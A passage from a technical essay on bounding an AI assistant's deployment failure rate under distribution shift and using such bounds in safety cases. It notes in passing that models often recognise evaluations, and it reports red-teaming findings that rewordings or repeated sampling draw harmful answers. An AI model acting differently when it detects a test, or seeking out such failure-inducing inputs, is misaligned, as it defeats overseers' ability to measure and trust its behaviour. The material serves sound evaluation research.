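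With real windows, chance makes the estimates differ. Suppose an assessor samples 30,000 replies a week and the true failure rate stays at 10 per 100,000. Each week's sample then contains three failures on average. Over eight weeks, the lowest observed weekly rate will average about 3 per 100,000 and the highest about 19. Collecting more weeks of data widens the gap. After a year, the lowest rate will usually be 0 and the highest about 25.

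Longer windows reduce the noise. If the assessor groups the same eight weeks into two windows of four weeks, the two rates will average about 8 and 12. But longer windows also hide short surges. If the failure rate is 40 per 100,000 for two days of a week and 5 per 100,000 for the other five days, the weekly rate is 15 per 100,000.

*Generalized linear models under distribution uncertainty* (Li and Yang, 2026) shows the same trade-off in simulations with outcomes of 0 or 1. The true bounds were −3 and 1 on the log-odds scale, or probabilities of about 5% and 73% for an average case. With windows of 180 observations, the estimates widened from −3.12 and 1.08 to −3.20 and 1.10 as the data grew from 400 to 2,000 observations. When conditions stayed stable long enough for windows of 980 observations, the estimates were −3.03 and 1.02. The paper's proof that the method works in large samples requires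 windows that keep growing but still fit inside the periods when the rate is at its extremes.

An assessor can check how much of the range is noise by shuffling the order of the log entries and recalculating the smallest and largest rates. Only the part of the original range that goes beyond the shuffled range is evidence that the failure rate changed.

Another way to choose the window length is to see which one would have worked in the past. Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, did this for stock indices. They estimated the smallest and largest volatility over moving windows and used them to predict a daily loss that the market should exceed on 1% of days. For the NASDAQ index, with 1,000 days of history, windows of 350 days gave the right frequency. They chose this length using the same data on which they reported its accuracy, so the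 good match is partly a result of that choice. For the Chinese CSI300 index, they found no window length that worked.

The frequency for the NASDAQ also took about 3,000 daily forecasts to settle, or about twelve years of trading. No AI product has a comparable record, and a developer that releases a new model every few months will never build one from releases alone.

Fröhlich and Williamson raise a more basic difficulty. They study an older estimator that tracks the average failure rate since the start of the record and takes its lowest value, ignoring the earliest averages because they are noisy. They prove that this estimate never settles for some sequences the set permits. For example, use may alternate between a low-risk and a high-risk profile, with each phase so much longer than the last that it dominates every average the estimator still considers. The estimated lower rate then drifts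 up during each high-risk phase. Fröhlich and Williamson conjecture that no reasonable estimator can succeed for every permitted sequence.

Any estimate from windows therefore assumes that the worst conditions have already occurred and lasted long enough to fill a window. Even if tool tasks never exceeded 4% of the assistant's weekly traffic in six months of logs, they could reach 15% in the week after a popular new integration is released.

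## Changes that reweighting the test inputs cannot represent

A new integration can raise the share of tool tasks, bring in tasks that nobody tested, and change how the assistant behaves on the old ones. Sets built on stratum shares or density ratios can represent only the first of these changes, because they describe deployment by reweighting the test results. Reweighting requires that every kind of input in deployment could also have occurred in the test, and that the system fails on each kind as often as it did in the test. To get a bound, an assessor must also limit the shares or the density ratio. Those limits are hard to defend when users choose inputs because the system fails on them, or when the system's actions change the inputs it receives next.

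### Inputs that the test could not contain

If a kind of input has probability zero under P but positive probability under Q, its density ratio is infinite, and the test has no results for it that could be reweighted. If such inputs make up a share e of Q, the assessor can only count them all as failures, which adds up to e to the upper rate.

Hodge and colleagues describe two ways a car's traffic-sign detector can encounter an unfamiliar sign. A car built for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain, or a European sign so rare that the training images hardly included it. A manufacturer can exclude the Chinese sign by restricting where the car may drive, but the safety case has to cover the rare European sign because it is within the operating domain.

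The usual remedy is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during use and hands them to a person. With a tolerable failure rate of 0.002, at most 0.028% of the invented assistant's tasks can be unfamiliar and undetected. If 0.5% of its tasks are unlike anything in the test, the monitor has to catch about 94% of them. If it also flags 2% of familiar tasks, a service with 10,000 tasks a day will send about 250 to a person, of which fewer than 50 are unfamiliar. The 94% is also hard to verify, because testers can only measure it on unfamiliar inputs that somebody has already thought of.

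### Different behaviour on the same input

Suppose a supplier changes the format of the dates a calendar tool returns. Users send the same requests as before, but the assistant now books more meetings on the wrong day. The usage logs show no change in the inputs, so every density ratio is 1, and reweighting gives the old failure rate.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared this kind of change with a change in the mix of inputs. They studied selective predictors, which abstain when they don't seem reliable enough. The predictors sorted user requests by intent, and the target was a precision of at least 90%, where precision is the share of answers that are correct. Coverage is the share of requests answered.

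Out-of-scope requests, which matched none of the listed intents, made up 6.25% of the original evaluation pool. When Priye and colleagues raised their share to 30%, precision under the old thresholds fell to 0.753. Reweighting could help here because the test data contained such requests. Out-of-scope requests needed a weight of 4.8 and the others a weight of about 0.75. In another set of trials, Priye and colleagues left the requests unchanged and turned some of the predictor's confident, correct answers into errors.

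| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Changed outcomes, severity 5% | New labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Changed outcomes, severity 10% | New labels | No certificate | 0 |

With exact weights, the predictor met its target again but answered fewer than half of the requests. With weights estimated from the data, it answered more requests but missed the target, so even a change that reweighting can represent is risky if the weights are wrong. The ratios contained no information about the changed outcomes, and only newly labelled cases helped. The simulated change was harsh because it affected exactly the confident answers on which a selective predictor relies. A real change might also affect answers the predictor already withholds.

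An assessor can allow for conditional shift by letting the failure rate in stratum k rise by a factor of up to m_k. If every stratum's rate could double, the assistant's upper rate would be 0.00344. The arithmetic is the same as for L_k, the cap on changes in the mix within a stratum. But while logs of inputs can support a value of L_k, supporting a value of m_k requires graded outcomes from surroundings like those in deployment.

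Such surroundings are difficult to provide for an agent. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to forecast. They also note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulation in which every tool works may underestimate the failure rate. Testers can include timeouts and lost connections. It is harder to correct for a model that recognises tests, as the models in their study often could, because making the tests more varied does not help if the model still recognises them.

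### Users who search for failures

Some users choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds. If the system always fails on one prompt, an attacker who knows the prompt can send only that prompt. The ambiguity set must then include the distribution that puts all its probability on that prompt, and the upper failure rate is 1. When outputs are random, the upper failure rate is the highest failure probability of any prompt the attacker can find.

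That probability can be far higher than the one for the prompt a tester wrote. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none of them intended to defeat a safeguard. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. At that rate, sending the worst rewording five times would give a 65% chance of at least one harmful answer.

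Simply repeating a request can also elicit a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they instead sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. These are small open models, and the judge that graded the answers can make mistakes, but repeating a prompt raises the chance of a failure in any system with random outputs.

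Developers can limit attackers' share of the traffic by restricting repeated attempts and closing accounts. If attackers send 0.02% of the assistant's tasks and always succeed, the upper rate rises only from 0.00172 to 0.00192. This bound is of limited use because attackers' share can jump as soon as someone publishes a working prompt, and because attackers usually want the most harmful outputs, which count the same as a wrong date in a failure rate. For attacks, measuring how much effort skilled people need to find a failure is more informative.

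### Inputs that the system itself changes

Electricity networks provide a measured example of a system that shifts its own inputs. Grid operators check whether the loss of any single line would overload another. To save time, they skip the full calculation for outages that a quick approximation predicts are harmless. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, set a threshold for skipping outages using data from a conventional way of sharing power generation among plants. The threshold was meant to ensure that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload.

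Manoharan then replaced the conventional policy with a controller that minimised cost. Electricity demand stayed the same, but under the new controller the share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Among the skipped outages the share was 16.6%, above the 15% limit. In a harsher test on a larger network, where Manoharan imitated such a shift by changing the loads, a threshold based on past data let through 67.1%.

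An AI assistant could change its inputs in a similar way. Suppose tool tasks make up 4% of its work and fail at a rate of 0.01, contributing 0.0004 to the overall failure rate. The developer halves the failure rate of tool tasks, users notice, and these tasks grow to 10% of the total. Their contribution rises to 0.0005, so tool-task failures make up a larger share of all tasks after the repair than before it. An agent can also change its inputs within a single task. If it writes a faulty file and reads it again an hour later, that file is an input that no fixed list of test prompts contains.

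Peng's law of large numbers allows the distribution to respond to earlier outcomes, as long as it stays within the ambiguity set. The theorem therefore still applies when there is feedback, but feedback weakens the evidence that the set contains the deployment distribution, because the logs come from people using an earlier system. A developer can collect better evidence by releasing the new system to a few users first and checking how the share of their inputs in each stratum changes over several weeks. Whole conversations and complete agent runs are also better tests than single replies. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next reply, and acknowledge that this may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. However, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments.

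### Failures too rare for the test set

A test can miss a failure even if nothing changes between testing and deployment. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million leads to a serious failure. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting such failures from tests in which none occurs.

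For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This number carries information even when every answer in the test was acceptable. They convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

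$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Let Q_p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n and solving for p gives a power law:

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = C\,n^{-c}, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies the size of the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. The forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase.

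| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The method's forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

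The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Its forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with more than 3 for the simpler method. Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, in place of the probability of any harmful answer.

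For a severe failure, the developer may care most about whether it happens at all. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million probability of eliciting a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. If the assessor can justify a cap L on the density ratio, the share of queries above any score is at most L times as high in deployment as in testing. To allow for some shift within that cap, the assessor should use the forecast for Ln queries instead of n. In the illustration, a cap of 15 raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.079.

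The cap does not help when the test is missing a rare kind of query whose scores are much higher than the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, with the risk defined as a reply that begins with an offensive word, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested. In one example the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that sampling noise tends to push these forecasts upwards. This fits the small share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found, but it does not protect against a missing kind of query. They propose training models so that their highest risk scores follow a straight line, which makes the forecast more accurate but requires changing the system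 being assessed.

Other methods need fewer samples to measure small probabilities. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, then reweight the results to recover the original model's rate. They can thus estimate elicitation probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead reverse the effect of a model's safety training, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolate back. They estimated rates down to one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 graded outputs. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference value.

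Both methods need access to the model's internals or its full output probabilities. They also start from given prompts, so neither measures how often users will send such prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures across prompts without that access. Its method raises the severity threshold in stages and multiplies together the share of prompts that pass each one. If one prompt in ten passes at each of five stages, the estimated probability is one in 100,000. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

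### Auditing live traffic

A random sample of live tasks reflects both current inputs and the system's current behaviour, so its failure rate needs no reweighting, and the bound holds even if both have changed since the test. Manoharan used this idea to repair the screening of power networks. Before each decision, the method runs the full calculation on randomly chosen outages and uses the results to decide which of the others it can skip. With the cost-minimising controller, 4.3% of the outages it skipped would have caused an overload, compared with 16.6% under the old threshold. The method required more computation because it fully checked 84% of outages instead of 54%.

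The number of cases an audit must check without finding a failure follows from the same calculation as the rule of three. At 90% confidence, Manoharan's limit of 15% requires 15 clean cases, and a limit of 5% requires 45. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,302, or about 3,000 at 95% confidence. A computer checks a power-line outage in milliseconds, but a person might need five minutes to judge one of the assistant's tasks, so 3,000 tasks would take 250 hours. A developer who wants 95% confidence in a year's 52 weekly audits together has to divide the 5% error among them, which raises the number to about 6,900 tasks a week.

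The sample must be random, so user complaints can't be used as the sample, because people report only the failures they notice. If privacy rules prevent the audit from sampling some customers' conversations, the bound doesn't cover those customers. The audit also needs an oracle that recognises failures, as a test before release does.

Small changes take time to detect. With 10,000 tasks a day, auditing 5% of them produces 3,000 graded cases in six days. If the failure rate has risen to 0.002, about 120 tasks will have failed in that time, and the audit will have included about six of them. Priye and colleagues also simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tested for changes at 40 checkpoints. When 2.5% of outcomes had changed, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, partly because checking so often requires a stricter threshold at each checkpoint to keep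 false alarms rare.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and using the fitted line to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast depends less on the old test distribution because the queries come from current use, but a sudden change can still make it wrong.

An audit also covers only the period its sample came from. To make a claim about next week, the assessor again needs an ambiguity set, now centred on this week's inputs and behaviour. Manoharan's method avoids this because the list of possible outages is complete before the operator acts, so the audit and the decision concern the same cases. A developer could do the same for work that can wait, such as a batch of documents processed overnight, by auditing a sample before releasing the results. This would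 not work for a live chat, where the user reads the answer before anyone audits it.

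## Judging whether the interval is narrow enough for a safety case

An interval is narrow enough for a safety case when it lies entirely on one side of the tolerable rate. Someone must therefore set the tolerable rate before anyone can judge the interval.

### Supported, refuted or undecided

Write τ for the tolerable rate, and R̲ and R̄ for the ends of the interval. The claim that the failure rate in deployment is at most τ is

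- supported if R̄ ≤ τ,
- refuted if R̲ > τ,
- undecided if R̲ ≤ τ < R̄.

The hypothetical assistant's failure-rate interval, 0.000235 to 0.00172, supports the claim that its failure rate is tolerable if the maximum tolerable rate is 0.002, refutes it if the maximum is 0.0001, and leaves it undecided if the maximum is 0.001.

The developer has to justify the claim in a safety case, so an undecided result blocks the release just as a refutation does. But after an undecided result, the developer can rule out the worst profiles with evidence, or prevent them from occurring, instead of improving the system. Improving the system may still be easiest. Halving the assistant's failure rate on tool tasks would lower its upper rate to 0.00097, just under the limit.

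These verdicts apply when the failure rates are known. When the rates are estimated from a finite test, the assessor should compare τ with an upper confidence limit on R̄ to support the claim, and with a lower confidence limit on R̲ to refute it. A test without failures can never refute a claim, because the lower confidence limit is then 0.

### A cap in place of a belief

Suppose the developer limits tool tasks to 5% of traffic. The worst remaining profile has 75% routine questions, 20% medical and legal questions and 5% tool tasks, which gives an upper rate of 0.000075 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 = 0.000775. This supports the claim at 0.001 without any new information about the users, because the software now enforces a limit that the developer would otherwise have to assume.

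Such a rule is easy to monitor. The software can count every tool call, so checking the share requires neither sampling nor an oracle. The claim also has some margin for error, since it holds until tool tasks reach 7.3% of traffic. If traffic stays within the cap, the failure rate on tool tasks could rise from 0.01 to 0.0145 before the claim failed.

Testing still has to show that the failure rate is low. By the rule of three, the cap reduces the number of tests the assistant must pass without a failure from 3,900 to 3,600, of which 150 are tool tasks. The assistant would have about a 9% chance of passing all 3,600, compared with a 0.4% chance of passing the 3,900 needed without the cap. Its true upper failure rate is acceptable, but so close to the limit that a developer would need a much longer test, with some failures permitted, to have a good chance of showing that it is acceptable.

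A cap on the share of tool tasks also has drawbacks. If 15 of every 100 requests are tool tasks, the software has to refuse about 70% of them to keep their share of accepted tasks at 5%. Some of the refused users will paste their files into the chat and ask for the same work as text, which makes the questions counted as routine harder. The cap also doesn't limit the number of failures. A service with 10,000 tasks a day, 1,500 of them with tools, has about 15 failures a day on tool tasks. If it gains 20,000 routine questions a day, the share of tool tasks drops to 5%, but tool tasks still produce about 15 failures a day. Where harm depends on the number of failures, the developer should cap the number of tool tasks.

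The safety case should list the cap as a condition and name the counter that monitors it, the share that triggers an alarm and the person who can switch the tools off. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in other safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. The claim at 0.001 loses its support as soon as the developer lifts the cap.

### The bound as one part of an argument

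The calculation establishes only a conditional claim: if the deployment distribution stays in the set, the failure rate is at most 0.000775. To drop the condition, the developer needs separate evidence for each of these claims:

1. The failure rates in the strata are no higher than stated. The evidence is the test.
2. The shares stay within their ranges. The evidence is the cap and the usage logs.
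3. The system behaves in deployment as it did in the test, and the mix of inputs within each stratum stays the same. The evidence is a pilot or an audit of live traffic.
4. The oracle recognises failures. The evidence is its record on answers known to be wrong.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses how confident anyone should be in a safety case as a whole. It separates confidence in a claim from the claim itself, even when the claim is about a probability. For example, if a weather forecaster predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes the forecaster's record, not the weather. Similarly, the figure 0.000775 describes the assistant, while 90% confidence in that figure describes the argument for it.

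Barrett and colleagues combine confidence in the parts of the argument using two rules from Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. If the argument needs every part to be true, confidence in the whole is at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts about the parts. If the parts are also independent, it is the product of the confidences. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the failure rates, 98% sure of the shares, 95% sure that behaviour and mix are unchanged, and 97% sure of the oracle. The doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure of the claim, or 86% sure if the parts are independent. A confidence limit doesn't give the probability that the failure rates are as low as claimed, so the 95% for those rates has to come from another method, such as conservative Bayesian inference.

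When Barrett and colleagues applied the rules to a small part of an argument about cyberattacks, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. A complete safety case has many more components. They doubt that anyone can reach such confidence in claims about future events, and they cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, only one of whom thought well of quantitative methods. The rules also penalise thoroughness, because stating an assumption the argument already relied on lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals mainly to compare arguments. That comparison is useful here. With doubts of 5%, 2%, 5% and 3%, better logs could raise the total by at most two percentage points, while a pilot could raise it by up to five.

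One assumption in the cyberattack example is that a test of an emergency shutdown represents real conditions. Evaluations of AI systems usually depend on a similar assumption, which is nearly always false if taken literally. A weaker assumption, that at most 5% of deployment inputs are tool tasks, may well be true.

### If the claim turns out to be wrong

Confidence of 85% leaves open what happens in the other 15% of cases. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems that passed careful assessment and proved much more dangerous than claimed. If a claimed bound q_L is true with probability p_L, and the failure rate is at most q_H otherwise, the expected failure rate is at most

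$$p_L\, q_L + (1-p_L)\, q_H$$

If the claimed bound is one in a billion, confidence in it is 99%, and q_H is one in a thousand, the result is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so proving a tighter bound with the same confidence would barely reduce it.

The assistant's claimed bound is less extreme, so the doubt matters less. Suppose the capped set is right with probability 95%. With probability 4% the cap fails but the original ranges hold, and with probability 1% everything could be a tool task. The expected failure rate is then at most

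$$0.95 \times 0.000775 + 0.04 \times 0.00172 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000905$$

which is still below 0.001. But if the system could fail on every task in the last case, that 1% would add 0.01 by itself, ten times the tolerable rate. Limiting how bad a surprise can be, for instance by being able to withdraw the tools within minutes, can therefore be worth more than a tighter bound. Bishop and colleagues recommend fallback claims of this sort, and layers of defence in the system to match them.

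### Surviving many uses

For some failures, the number that matters is the chance that none occurs during the whole life of the system, which is (1 − q)^t for t independent uses at a failure rate of q. An assessor who is unsure of q has to average this over the possible values. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, show that if the mean of q is q*, then

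$$(1-q^*)^t \;\le\; \text{probability of survival} \;\le\; 1-q^*$$

The lower bound holds because (1 − q)^t is a convex function of q, so its average over q is at least its value at the mean of q. Treating the mean as the true rate is therefore pessimistic. The upper bound corresponds to a system that has probability 1 − q* of never failing and probability q* of always failing.

The gap between the bounds can be very large. In one example, a system with a failure rate known to be almost exactly 0.0001 has a 90.5% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without failing. Another system has a mean failure rate of 0.01, a hundred times as high, but its chance is nearly 99% because it is almost certainly perfect and has only a small chance of being useless.

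For the assistant without the cap, equal weights on the five corner profiles give a mean failure rate of 0.001045. Treating this mean as the known rate gives a 35% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. Averaging that chance over the five profiles instead gives 43%, assuming the profile stays the same for all 1,000 tasks. If a new profile were chosen for each task, the chance would be 35%.

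An assessor with an ambiguity set does not need to assign weights to the profiles. The mean failure rate is at most R̄ under every distribution over the profiles, so the chance of completing t tasks without a failure is at least (1 − R̄)^t. For 1,000 tasks, the cap raises this lower bound from 18% to 46%.

Strigini and Wright warn, based on their theorem, that a regulator who cautiously asks for a wider spread around an agreed mean failure rate will get a higher predicted chance of survival. Ambiguity sets don't have this problem, because adding profiles to a set cannot lower its upper failure rate.

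A bound of this size is no help against failures that must never happen. A failure rate of 0.000775 means 775,000 failures over a billion tasks, and even a rate of one in a billion leaves only a 37% chance of none. To have a 95% chance of no failure in N uses, the rate must be below about 0.05/N. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 58N tests without a failure, or 58 billion tests for a billion uses. Strigini and Wright suggest that for very simple software, engineers may be able to argue instead that it has no dangerous faults at all. That argument is hard to make for a language model. For catastrophic failures, the safety case has to rest mainly on what prevents a wrong output from doing harm, such as restricted permissions, backups and human approval.

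### What an interval makes visible

The economist Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory of estimating with weak assumptions, describes a law of decreasing credibility, under which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He advises showing what follows from weak assumptions before adding stronger ones. For the assistant without conditional shift, this approach gives the following.

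| Assumption about use | Failure rate | Claim at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Any mix of the three strata | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Undecided |
| The original ranges | 0.000235 to 0.00172 | Undecided |
| The original ranges, with tool tasks capped at 5% | 0.000235 to 0.000775 | Supported |
| The same shares as in the test | 0.00028 | Supported |

A reader who rejects the assumption in the last row can use a higher row whose assumption seems defensible. Someone who sees only the figure 0.00028 can't do this, and may not realise that it depends on an assumption about users. If the tolerable rate is 0.0001, the interval also lets the developer and a critic agree that the assistant isn't good enough, even if they disagree about every share within the ranges.

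### Averaging over the profiles

Bayesians object that the edge of the set is as arbitrary as any prior, because a profile with 15% tool tasks counts in full and one with 15.1% does not count at all. They prefer the average over the profiles, which gives a decision-maker a single number to use. Averaging is also established practice in nuclear risk assessment, where guidance that Strigini and Wright quote specifies the mean as the value to compare with the limit for most regulatory purposes.

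With equal weights on the five corners, the assistant's average failure rate is just above the tolerable rate of 0.001, so it fails. If the two corners with 1% tool tasks get a weight of 0.3 each and the other three get equal shares of the remaining 0.4, the average is 0.0008 and it passes. The ranges give no reason to prefer either set of weights. Walley's reply to the Bayesians is that when there is little evidence, the numbers should be imprecise to reflect that.

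The edge of the set is arbitrary too, but its exact position often doesn't matter. At a tolerable rate of 0.002, the claim has support if the assessor's upper limit for tool tasks is at most 18%. At 0.001, the limit has to be below 7.3%. The assessor can publish these thresholds and let others judge whether the evidence supports a limit that low. If the evidence can't distinguish 7% from 8%, the verdict at 0.001 depends on an arbitrary choice, and the Bayesian objection is right. A careful Bayesian could do something similar by trying many weights, but the range of averages over all possible weights is the same interval.

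Averaging is more attractive to someone who makes many of these decisions. A company that releases fifty unrelated products can expect its errors about how they will be used to partly cancel out, if its weights are sensible. Errors within one product don't cancel, because all the tasks share the same profile. A million tasks will produce between about 235 and 1,720 failures, and averaging the possibilities in advance doesn't protect users if the high figure is the true one.

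### Blocking a system that would help

Worst-case reasoning can also keep good systems out of use. The first Ariane 5 rocket had a design fault that was certain to destroy it, so an engineer can never completely rule out a failure probability of 1 for a new complex system. Strigini and Wright point out that an assessor who always assumed the worst conceivable rate would reject systems that are probably quite reliable. Habli and colleagues likewise argue that a safety case should weigh safety against other values, such as fairness and people's autonomy.

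The right comparison is often with whatever people would use instead. Suppose the alternative to the assistant is an older product that fails on 0.0005 of routine questions, 0.002 of medical and legal questions and 0.008 of tasks with tools. Over the original ranges, its interval is 0.000635 to 0.00185. This overlaps with the assistant's, so comparing the two intervals suggests that either product might be better. But both would face the same users. The difference between their failure rates, assistant minus older product, is

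$$-0.0004\,r - 0.001\,m + 0.002\,t$$

where r, m and t are the shares of the three strata. At the five corners it ranges from −0.000496 to −0.000064. The assistant is better under every profile in the set, even though it is worse on tool tasks and its own claim at 0.001 is undecided. Blocking it would leave users with more failures, whatever the profile. An assessor should therefore report the interval for the difference whenever a real alternative exists.

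Guarding against the worst case need not reduce average performance much. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes each prediction by guarding against the worst distribution in a set. They report that it avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little expected performance across classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning. Its sets are small where the training data contain many similar cases, so the system is very cautious only where such cases are few. However, a decision to release a product does not allow caution to be adjusted case by case, as it was for these individual predictions.

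### Sets that never learn

If a set of priors is too wide, no amount of good evidence lowers the upper end of the interval. Suppose an assessor will say only that the expected failure rate on tool tasks is 0.01, and keeps every prior with that mean. One of these priors puts all its probability on a rate of exactly 0.01. Bayes' rule leaves that prior unchanged, so the upper expectation is still 0.01 after a million tests without a failure. Strigini and Wright note that describing a prior by its mean alone rules out optimistic errors but also makes testing pointless.

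One remedy is to limit the priors from the start. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which earlier gave a range for the stratum shares, also applies to failures. With s = 2, the upper end falls from 1 to 2/452, or about 0.0044, after 450 tests without a failure.

Another option is to discard distributions that fit the data badly. Löhr and colleagues keep only those under which the observed results are at least a chosen fraction as likely as under the best-fitting distribution. With a fraction of 5%, the assessor can rule out a failure rate of 0.01 after 299 tests without a failure. More generally, n similar tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three. This method goes beyond Bayes' rule, which updates every prior without removing any.

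The upper bound can still fall slowly as evidence accumulates. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, someone is 80% sure that a failure rate is at most one in 100,000. It takes 1,000 uses without an accident to bring the upper bound on the expected rate down to one in 10,000.

None of this applies to the ranges for the stratum shares. Those ranges depend on evidence about how people use the assistant, so they shouldn't shrink however many tests it passes.

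### Refusing two bets that together cannot lose

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would not reason with sets of probabilities. Suppose someone's probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range, so someone who accepts a bet only when its expected value is positive across the whole range may refuse both.

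The same thing can happen with the assistant. The agent will pay at most $0.235 for the claim that pays $1,000 if a task fails, and will sell it for no less than $1.72. If somebody offers to sell the agent this claim for $0.80, and then to buy it back for $1.00, the agent declines each offer and forgoes a guaranteed 20 cents. An agent who averaged over the five corners would value the claim at just under $1.05 and accept the first offer.

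Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The agent could trade at the midpoint of the interval, about $0.98, but if evidence can justify such an exact price, it could have justified an exact probability. The agent could narrow its beliefs after declining the first offer, but declining an offer isn't evidence about failures. Or it could plan to accept the second offer because it declined the first, but Elga objects that the first offer no longer affects how much money the second will bring.

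In reply, *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga withdraws part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), explaining that an agent who thinks ahead and picks the option with the best worst-case expected value will escape the trap. The agent buys the claim for $0.80 because it foresees that it would then certainly sell for $1.00, since keeping the claim could mean an expected loss of $0.565.

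A developer who has two reviewers separately assess an insurance contract and its reinsurance could still turn down a certain profit, so linked decisions should go to one reviewer. The verdict on a single release isn't a sequence of linked decisions, so Elga's argument doesn't affect it.

### Information that widens the interval

Elga adds that this worst-case rule has its own drawback, because an agent who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid information. This can happen because of dilation, in which an interval widens whatever an observation reveals. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* credits Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman with the first systematic study of dilation, in 1993.

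Suppose a large audit finds that the assistant fails on 0.001 of live tasks. Half of all tasks come from paying customers, but the auditors didn't record which ones. The probability that a task both fails and comes from a paying customer could be anything from 0 to 0.001. Dividing by one half gives a failure rate for paying customers between 0 and 0.002, and the same argument gives the same interval for everyone else. So when the assessor learns which group sent a task, the exact rate of 0.001 widens to an interval from 0 to 0.002, whichever group it was. If the tolerable rate is 0.0015, the audit supports the claim for all tasks together but leaves it undecided for each group.

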